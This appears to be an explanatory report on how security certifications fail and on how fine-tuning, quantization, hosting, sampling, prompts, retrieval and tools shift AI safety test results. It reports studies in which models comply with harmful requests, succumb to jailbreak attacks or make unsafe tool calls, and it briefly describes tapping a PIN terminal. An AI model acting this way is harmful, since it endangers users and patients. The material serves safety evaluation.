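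A small change matters most when the product's security depends on one setting. Janovsky and colleagues examined an update to a certified product with a vulnerable feature that was off by default. The vendor changed the manual so that the feature would stay off, but apparently left the vulnerable code in the product. A customer who switched the feature on would leave the certified configuration and become open to attack.

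Nobody has the job of watching whether a certified product stays in its certified configuration. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a US defence task force chaired by Willis Ware anticipated this problem in 1970. Its report proposed certifying a system's design, then each installation, including the staff and procedures around it, and then recertifying periodically. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify designs. Murdoch and colleagues write that checking the installation is often an afterthought and is done with far less rigour.

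Cryptographic modules have for years had indicators that show whether they are in the mode approved under FIPS 140, and some vendors supply tools that check for a certified configuration. The clinic has no such indicator or tool. If a receptionist edited a preparation sheet on Monday and a developer loosened the output filter on Tuesday because it kept blocking appointment reminders, the chat window would still look the same to patients.

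### What buyers take "certified" to mean

In its article on the 2018 Hikvision certificate, the trade outlet IFSEC Global wrote that certification reassures customers about "minimum standards around security, reliability and privacy protection". But Hikvision's security target states that the cameras do not keep video confidential when they send it across the network, and that the evaluation excludes face detection and privacy masking. Someone worried about privacy would probably ask about these things first.

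Vendors have reason to encourage broad readings of their certifications. Anderson recalls that Oracle began advertising its products as "Unbreakable" after September 2001, and claimed that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented an extra million dollars invested in security. The campaign faded after several people found ways to break the products.

Patel argues that the certificate is part of the problem. By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly, how far it searched for vulnerabilities, and exactly which settings it used. The certificate reduces all of this to "certified" or "not certified". The security target and certification report contain much more detail, but buyers rarely open them.

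Janovsky and colleagues found that vendors define the boundary of what is certified informally and scatter the definition across several documents, which makes it hard for users to tell whether a product is in its certified configuration. When the researchers counted vulnerabilities, they treated every part of a certified product as if it were inside the boundary. They acknowledge that this is technically an error, but believe it matches what most users expect a certificate to cover.

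### When the certified function itself fails

Some certified products fail even when customers use them as intended. The best-documented case is PIN-entry devices, the terminals on which shoppers type their card PINs. Their protection profile required them to resist or detect any attempt to add a device that records PINs. Murdoch and colleagues showed that several models on the market did neither.

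One of the card terminals, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment at the back large enough to hide a recording device. An attacker only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published.

This case differs from the Windows and camera cases because resistance to tampering was inside the evaluated scope. A shopkeeper could have followed every instruction and still had a terminal that was easy to tap. Preventing this would have taken a better test, or someone willing to reject the result. A clearer statement of the configuration would not have helped.

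A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government certification body, which could have rejected the evaluation, had ever been involved. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation and were refused a copy of the report, although both should be public under Common Criteria. The UK banking industry's representative body called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified", but vendors still claimed certification. Anderson reports that Visa refused to withdraw its own approval, and that the UK government said the matter was not its problem because nobody had registered the evaluation with it.

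Proper certification does not rule out security flaws. In 2017 researchers published ROCA, a flaw that made an Infineon library generate RSA keys weak enough that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. Patel notes that the affected chips were certified at high assurance levels.

### What the certificate records show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how certified products fare in general. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria portal, together with more than 10,000 documents. Their software matched each product by vendor, name and version to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

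The software linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. This is probably a large underestimate, because the software found a matching database entry for only 684 certificates, about half of which had a vulnerability. Smart cards hardly appear among the matches because their makers do not use the database as their main way of reporting flaws. *Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up from the same project, puts smart cards at 32% of all certificates.

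About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified and 41% before. Vendors may have patched some of the earlier flaws before submitting their products, and the public documents do not show which patches they applied, so the 41% is not a count of flaws that laboratories missed. The types of flaw resembled those in open-source software, and buffer overflows were the most common.

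Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not significantly fewer. The rank correlation between assurance level and severity was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Of nine individual assurance requirements examined, six were significantly correlated with lower severity (−0.24 to −0.35), with the strongest correlations for the two configuration management requirements, ALC_CMC and ALC_CMS.

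The paper calls these relationships strong, but correlations of this size are usually considered modest. They also don't show that the requirements caused the improvement, because a vendor that tracks its versions carefully may write better code anyway.

The team also read 25 updates to certified products with a known vulnerability. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In several others, a flaw was dismissed as outside the target of evaluation, although customers running the whole product still had it. The reasoning was left in a confidential report.

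None of these figures measures how often customers run certified products outside the certified configuration. The database records flaws in products, not customers' settings. Patel makes no claim about frequency, so the case that this happens often rests on individual examples, expert testimony and the difficulty of meeting some of the assumptions. It seems very likely that few small businesses keep their cameras on an isolated network, but neither study counted how many do.

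### Who chooses the laboratory

Economists who study security blame incentives for many of these failures. Under the Orange Book, the NSA evaluated products at public expense for the government, which would rely on them. Anderson writes that evaluations took two or three years, so evaluated products were one or two generations behind the market. European governments then introduced a scheme in which vendors paid for evaluation, and Common Criteria did the same.

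A vendor that chooses and pays its laboratory has a reason to look for one that asks fewer questions, charges less or finishes sooner. The main safeguards are that a government body issues the certificate and can withdraw a bad laboratory's licence. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

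Patel traces this criticism to Anderson and Fuloria (2009), who treat certification as a market in which sellers know far more than buyers. If buyers cannot tell a demanding evaluation from an easy one, they have no reason to pay extra for the demanding one, and vendors have little reason to buy it. Anderson and Fuloria argue that, at worst, certification becomes security theatre.

The argument also helps explain narrow boundaries. A vendor can call its product "certified" whether the laboratory examined most of it or only a small part, and examining a small part costs less. Patel reports that marketing departments often push for a wide boundary, while consultants look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. The clinic will face the same temptation to leave out whatever is hardest to test if it hires its own tester.

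NASA and the US Department of Energy have paid for evaluation in another way, by hiring the developer's competitors and tying their pay to how many bugs they find. This works when a single government customer is paying for the system and will rely on it, but most buyers of firewalls or cameras are not in that position.

The limits of certification are public. SERTIT's report on the Hikvision cameras advises buyers to check that the evaluated configuration matches their needs, follow the installation guidance exactly, and look for vulnerabilities discovered since. It also states that certification does not guarantee that a product has no vulnerabilities. A buyer who read the report would not be misled, but most people who depend on a camera or payment terminal did not buy it and have no say in how it is configured.

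There is also evidence that reviewers challenge what vendors submit. Patel found a published security target whose revision history records that the vendor widened the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. The 2026 Hikvision security target went through four rounds of changes after comments from the Dutch scheme and two more after European review meetings. Exact conformance is a stronger check, because it bars a vendor from dropping a mandatory function to save money. Murdoch and colleagues, though critical, accept that governments had good economic reasons to stop doing evaluations themselves and move to commercial laboratories.

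Patel is more hopeful than the list of failures suggests, because seven of the nine classes come from decisions that a product team controls. The laboratory's tests are often public, so a vendor can run them before the laboratory does. The vendor can also give a new device and the draft manual to someone who worked on neither, and see whether that person can get the device into the certified state. The two exceptions are vulnerability analysis, because no laboratory can search without limit, and drift, because the scheme certifies one version in one configuration and both start to change as soon as the product ships.

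## How weights, serving software and sampling settings change safety results

A changed setting undermines an earlier safety result only if it changes how the system behaves, and the size of the change is a poor predictor of whether it will. In recent studies, a short round of training on harmless examples raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from under 1% to as much as 59%, while some models compressed to about a third of their size refused almost exactly as before. Most of these measurements come from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, but outsiders generally cannot choose the numerical precision or serving software, so there is much less evidence about the most capable commercial systems.

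### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, usually to suit it to a task. It adjusts the weights to make the answers in those examples more likely. In a typical set of harmless instructions, every answer does what the user asked, so the training reinforces compliance and includes no examples of refusal. This is probably part of why models refuse less often after such training, though the full explanation is not settled.

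The largest recent measurement comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. Three datasets contained general instructions with answers, and two covered the narrow tasks of solving school maths problems (GSM8K) and answering medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify whether it complied.

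Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After LoRA on the instruction datasets it complied with 34% to 59%, and after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with 54% to 84%. Compliance may rise less in larger models. After LoRA on the same kind of data, Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% and Qwen3-32B with 13% to 22%. But this comparison covers only one model family, and Qwen3-32B had started at about 2%.

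Fine-tuning a model again on the same data can give different safety results. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and compliance differed between runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer who repeats a fine-tuning run with identical data therefore has a new model to test.

The type of data affects how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning, but not predictably enough for a developer to skip the test. One instruction dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models. The task datasets mostly had little effect on refusal, but GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety loss after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K. One of its two models was Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no such loss on the same dataset in Cao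 and colleagues' study. Differences in the training recipe or the safety test could explain the conflict. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), safety fell only slightly when models trained on a dataset they had generated themselves, which suggests that new content causes most of the loss, rather than the training process itself.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the original models. This held for all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the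 last token before the answer begins, and most in the models whose refusals had weakened most. A developer who checked only whether a model could still recognise harmful requests would have missed the weakened refusals.

Suppose the clinic fine-tuned an open model on 1,600 of its own past booking chats. The chats are harmless, but they consist almost entirely of an assistant doing what patients ask. A safety result for the original model would be weak evidence about the new one. The clinic also couldn't determine from the published studies whether training on its chats would affect safety more like training on Alpaca or more like training on maths problems.

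### Quantization

Quantization means storing numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, often in a format called BF16. A 4-bit version rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The rounding slightly changes the score of every possible next token, and when two tokens have close scores, their order can flip.

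A toy model with two weights per token shows how rounding weights can change safety results. Suppose one candidate for the first token of a reply begins a refusal and another begins a compliant answer. The model multiplies each token's two weights by the internal values 2 and 3, respectively, and adds the results. The 4-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1.

| Version | Token | Weights | Score |
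|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuse | 0.34, 0.44 | 2 × 0.34 + 3 × 0.44 = 2.00 |
| Original | Comply | 0.26, 0.47 | 2 × 0.26 + 3 × 0.47 = 1.93 |
| 4-bit | Refuse | 0.3, 0.4 | 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8 |
| 4-bit | Comply | 0.3, 0.5 | 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1 |

The original model refuses and the 4-bit copy complies, although no weight changed by more than 0.04. With 8 bits, the rounding steps are sixteen times finer, the scores are about 1.99 and 1.93, and the model still refuses. A real model adds up thousands of such products in each of many layers, so many of the rounding errors cancel, but one changed token at the start can change the rest of the reply.

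4-bit quantized models often score about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three sizes of Qwen 3.5 and found no clear difference in accuracy. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that many published accuracy losses from quantization are smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise.

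Quantizing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even when its text quality does not drop noticeably. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and their quantized formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the eleven versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, were among these nine. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed refusal by more than 3 points according to the main judge model. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and no human checked the labels.

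Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and preregistered the main tests. On 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, written to get past a model's refusals, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so its lower compliance was not purely an improvement. In a separate test of how easily an attack could override refusal, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% at full precision to 24.2% at 4 bits. Human labels suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

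Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B had refusal rates more than 20 percentage points lower than the original model's, whereas Kaya's default 4-bit version complied less than the original. The two studies used different prompts and quantization tools, so both results could be right, but together they rule out any simple statement about how 4-bit quantization affects the model.

Kaya then tested whether the cause was the amount of rounding error or its exact pattern. Random errors of the same size shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling it up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The pattern was therefore the cause, which explains why two formats with the same number of bits per weight can behave differently. Because the number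 of bits can't predict the safety effect, each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original.

Most effects are much smaller. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three models on benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal. The median score change was 1.7 points, though one score changed by 20.7. An evaluator who assumed that quantization makes little difference would usually be right, but would have no warning of the exceptions.

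A provider can also quantize the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. This doesn't change the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. With an 8-bit cache, the rates fell by less than 2 percentage points in six models. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

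The average refusal rate can also hide changes in both directions. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral 8x7B's rate rose from 37.5% to 38.4%, but the model complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had previously refused.

### The same weights at different hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and customers usually choose a host by price and speed. Hosts can differ in numerical precision, how much text the model can read or write, default sampling settings, and the software that turns the model's output into tool calls. Chat templates, the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply, can also differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, conclude that a model name is not enough to identify what a customer is buying. They benefit from that conclusion because they run a service that routes requests between hosts,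 but independent measurements support it.

Hosts don't always disclose these choices. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without explicitly saying so. Developers can also find it hard to check their own models on outside hosts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's response times varied by a factor of 2.3 across five outside hosts and the project's own servers. The team could not finish comparing answer quality, partly because several hosts did not offer the interface that most of its benchmarks needed.

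Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, has published the most systematic comparison of hosts. It runs a model's official weights on its own hardware as a reference, then tests each host on tool use, hard reasoning questions and recall from long documents. A score of 100% means the host matches the reference. In November 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed fifteen hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with scores from 78% at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock. Most were above 90%.

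The company has traced some of the gaps to specific settings. On the tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts read and format tool calls differently. For another model, GLM-5.2, the strictest limits on output length cut the reasoning score to half the reference or less because the host stopped the model before it had finished. A developer who sets up the serving software can have similar problems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The official service had produced 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors, but the first attempt on vLLM did not work properly at all.

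Host scores also change over time. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, an earlier snapshot, put Google at 72% and Groq, another host, at 86%. By November, Google was at 78% and Groq at 90%. The company had revised its long-document test in between, so the hosts may not have caused all of the change.

These tests measure accuracy, so a host that scores 80% is not necessarily 20% less safe. The results are most directly relevant to tests of dangerous capabilities. If a tester uses a host that corrupts tool calls to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the model will look less capable than it is, and someone who downloads the weights and runs them properly will have a more capable model than the one tested.

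There is little direct evidence on safety results. Durner reports on a personal blog that security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two setups. One used a consumer graphics card with Hugging Face's Transformers software, and the other used a data-centre chip with vLLM. The hardware and software both differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

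In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, changing one implementation detail at a time. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the chat template that Meta, the model's developer, recommends, and on 85% with the default template in Hugging Face's library. With Meta's template and an 8-bit version of the model, it succeeded on 71%. A competent researcher might make any of these choices without thinking to report it.

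### Temperature

For the clinic's date-of-birth check, a lower temperature turned an unlikely token into a very unlikely one. The full formula gives the probability of token *i* from its score *z*ᵢ and the scores of all the candidate tokens:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose three tokens could open the reply to a harmful request, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At *T* = 0.5 each score is doubled first, so the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Each token's probability is its exponential divided by the total at that temperature.

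| Token opens | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| A partial answer | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Full compliance | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

A tester would expect about 27 of 300 replies to open with full compliance at the higher temperature and about 5 at the lower one. If the two highest scores were swapped, lowering the temperature would make refusals rarer. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely, and raising it does the opposite, so no temperature is safest for every model and request.

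In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how sampling affects safety results for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between the five runs for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at a random temperature matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

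The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed 89% of requests for copyrighted text as unstable but none of those about self-harm, perhaps because developers give models clearer training on self-harm. A test set with many borderline requests will therefore make a model look less consistent.

Temperature's effect on the average is less clear. Full compliance in Larsen's study was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that Llama-based models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but Mistral-based models showed no visible difference.

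Sampling settings, combined with other evaluation choices, can change which model looks safer. Li, Fan and Zhuang ranked three models on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, while varying the sampling settings, prompt template, number of worked examples and scoring method. An evaluator could have produced any of the six possible rankings by choosing among ordinary combinations of these.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

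The same input often gives different outputs at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the token with the highest score. *The Unseen Variable* reports a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

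A server normally processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason answers vary, because batch size changes with the load on the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but customers cannot choose which batch their request joins. The differences affect only the last digits of each token's score, so they change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge.

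Batch conditions appear to have little effect on refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automated scoring flagged 63 changes in the first experiment, but a manual review found only 17 were real, or about 0.16% of the full set. In a larger experiment, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across 15 models, and more answers switched from compliance to refusal than the reverse.

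These figures are well below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0. Larsen counted changes across five runs and used three labels instead of two, both of which raise the number. Some of the changes came from the judge model labelling similar answers differently, and small shifts in wording probably account for much of the rest.

Providers can remove the variation caused by batching by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect prompts, 22 still changed label on standard vLLM, but none did with this method. All 1,000 answers in Thinking Machines Lab's test also became identical. However, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and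 verification.

Even if a model's output is repeatable, a result may not apply to other hardware. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which chip type, chip count and numerical precision affected reasoning models' answers and accuracy at temperature 0.

### The number of attempts

If answers vary, the chance of seeing a failure depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, that chance is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

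Two evaluators could therefore test the same system with the same requests and correctly report success rates of 1% and 63%, because one tried each request once and the other counted a success if any of 100 attempts worked. Beyer and colleagues list mixing single-attempt and many-attempt results among the field's common faults. The configuration statement has to include the number of attempts, counting retries inside a harness, and the rule for counting them.

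The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue of real systems. Suppose 1% of requests fail every time and the other 99% never do. The single-attempt failure rate is again 1%, but trying every request 100 times still produces failures on only 1% of them. Larsen's results suggest that real models fall between these extremes, with most requests giving the same result each time and a minority varying. The average from single attempts does not determine the 100-attempt figure, so evaluators who want that figure have to measure it by repeating each request.

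Temperature also affects safety results. At temperature 0 with fully repeatable serving, 100 identical requests give 100 identical replies, so testers learn no more from them than from one. At temperature 1, the same weights can give different replies, so an attacker who sends the request 100 times has 100 chances of getting a harmful answer. A test at temperature 0 can therefore make a system look safe when a persistent user would soon get a harmful answer at a higher temperature.

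The clinic could reach 100 attempts through ordinary use, without an attacker. If its system's true failure rate were 1%, about the highest rate consistent with its test result, 100 independent conversations a week would carry a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in any given week.

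## How system prompts, retrieval, tools and safeguards change safety results

Most companies that build on an AI model don't change its weights or serving software. They write a system prompt, connect documents and tools, and decide which filters to run. These choices can change safety results by tens of percentage points. In tests of GPT-5.2 in February 2026, changing three sentences at the end of the system prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden action from 16% to 73%. Several of the studies below include leading commercial models, many of which have since been replaced by newer versions.

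### System prompts

A system prompt affects the probability of every token in the reply, and developers train models to give it priority over what the user writes. To measure its effect, researchers have to keep the weights and the user's request fixed and change only the system prompt.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, did this with six models acting as workplace assistants in fields such as finance, education and pharmaceuticals. Simulated users tried to make each assistant fetch data it should not have, such as patient records. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The researchers used the same basic system prompt throughout, either alone or with one of two endings. The safety ending told the model to check that each action was authorised and, if a request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain why it could not comply. The tool-use ending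 told it to call tools proactively and use all of them. Each figure below is the share of roughly 750 runs that were safe.

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety ending | Tool-use ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

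The safety prompt ending made every model safer, by 15 to 42 points. The ending that encouraged tool use made five models less safe but DeepSeek safer. With that ending, DeepSeek averaged only 1.8 tool calls per run, compared with 3.4 with the basic prompt. The prompt's wording gave no reason to expect this drop, and the researchers could not explain it.

Some runs in these results were safe only because the model didn't use tools. With the basic prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's 80% may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of an assistant like the clinic's, which needs a tool for almost every booking.

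A prompt that reduces harmful answers may have helped the model recognise harmful requests, or it may have made the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people make decisions under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

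*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

The researchers gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The average *c* was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and every model shifted in the same direction. Differences in *d*′ were small and varied between models. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this shift in *c* would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. More detailed prompts, with explicit conditions and a default for uncertain cases, also made models refuse more without reliably improving *d*′.

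These results are more reliable for the ten open models than for the three commercial ones, which answered only about 30 requests each. The automated labels are also imperfect. A human rater who checked 105 responses from the commercial models agreed with 69% of the labels.

If a clinic told its assistant to refuse whenever it was unsure, a tester who sent only harmful requests would record an improvement. But the assistant might also stop telling patients whether to fast before a blood test, and the tester would notice only by including ordinary questions.

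### Retrieved documents

The most obvious danger of a retrieval source is that a document contains the harmful answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) measured this with 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. It tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked it, and unrelated documents.

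Qwen 2.5 7B answered 15.9% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 82.9% when the documents included the answer. With those documents, the other four models' accuracy rose to between 41% and 91%. Automated safety judges flagged fewer answers as harmful than the models got right, partly because the judges did not flag some descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes that the researchers thought they probably should have. But for every model, the judges flagged more responses as harmful when the documents included the answer than in any other condition.

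Researchers disagree about whether harmless documents weaken safety too. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents classed as safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that a single retrieved document could weaken safety, and that more accurate retrieval did not prevent this. But in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, four of the five models gave harmful responses at about their original rate, or less often, when the documents were on topic but lacked the answer. Only Qwen became clearly worse. In one case it noted that the documents lacked the answer, then gave harmful instructions anyway.

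The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers sorted the documents. An and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier trained mainly on model responses, and acknowledge that it is less accurate on documents, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained harmful answers. The models also differed, and harmless documents may be a problem for only some of them.

All five models behaved most safely when given unrelated documents, partly because they replied that the documents did not cover the question. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one question about causing fatal car accidents as dangerous, whereas with gardening articles it said only that they did not mention the subject. A tester could mistake the safer behaviour for a stronger safeguard, but it might disappear once someone added a relevant document.

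Results also depend on what a search tool returns when it finds nothing useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models on questions that the available documents could not answer. An ordinary search tool returned irrelevant passages, and the models often copied a wrong answer from them. When the tool returned an explicit refusal instead, three models (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the questions on average, up from 24.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the same change raised the rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. These tests measured wrong answers rather than dangerous ones, but a wrong answer about fasting could harm a patient.

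A retrieval source can change every day, unlike a model's weights. Suppose the clinic's tester asks in June whether to stop taking blood thinners before a procedure, and the assistant refers the question to a nurse. In July a receptionist uploads a leaflet with advice on that question. The assistant can now repeat this advice to patients whose circumstances it doesn't fit, and only the output filter could block it. The June test covered the document store as it was in June. If an assistant searches the web, its developer doesn't even control who adds the documents.

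Some agents also save notes on past tasks to their own retrieval source, so their configuration changes through ordinary use. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless notes made an agent switch from a safe response to an unsafe one. For example, a note about lighting something in a household task could make the agent more likely to light something where it would be dangerous.

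### Tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions, adding the parts of an agent one at a time to find out where this change begins. Llama 3.1 8B showed the largest drop in refusals.

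| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% |
| A system prompt for agents, but no tools | 96.3% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to reply in text | 55.1% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to act | 9.6% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models between ordinary chat and the final condition, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. The agent prompt alone had little consistent effect, but visible tools lowered refusals in every model, even when models were instructed to reply in text. A developer who adds a tool and tells the model not to use it may still change how the model handles harmful requests. The comparison is imperfect because a judge model scored the chat replies, while software checked for specific calls in the tool conditions.

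The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, much as it did in the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues studied. With tools, however, the internal signal of harm had to be stronger before a model refused.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models tools and requests matching harmful ones that each model had refused in chat. The models made an unsafe tool call in 10% to 52% of these cases, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 37% to 11%, but it did not bring the rate to zero for any model.

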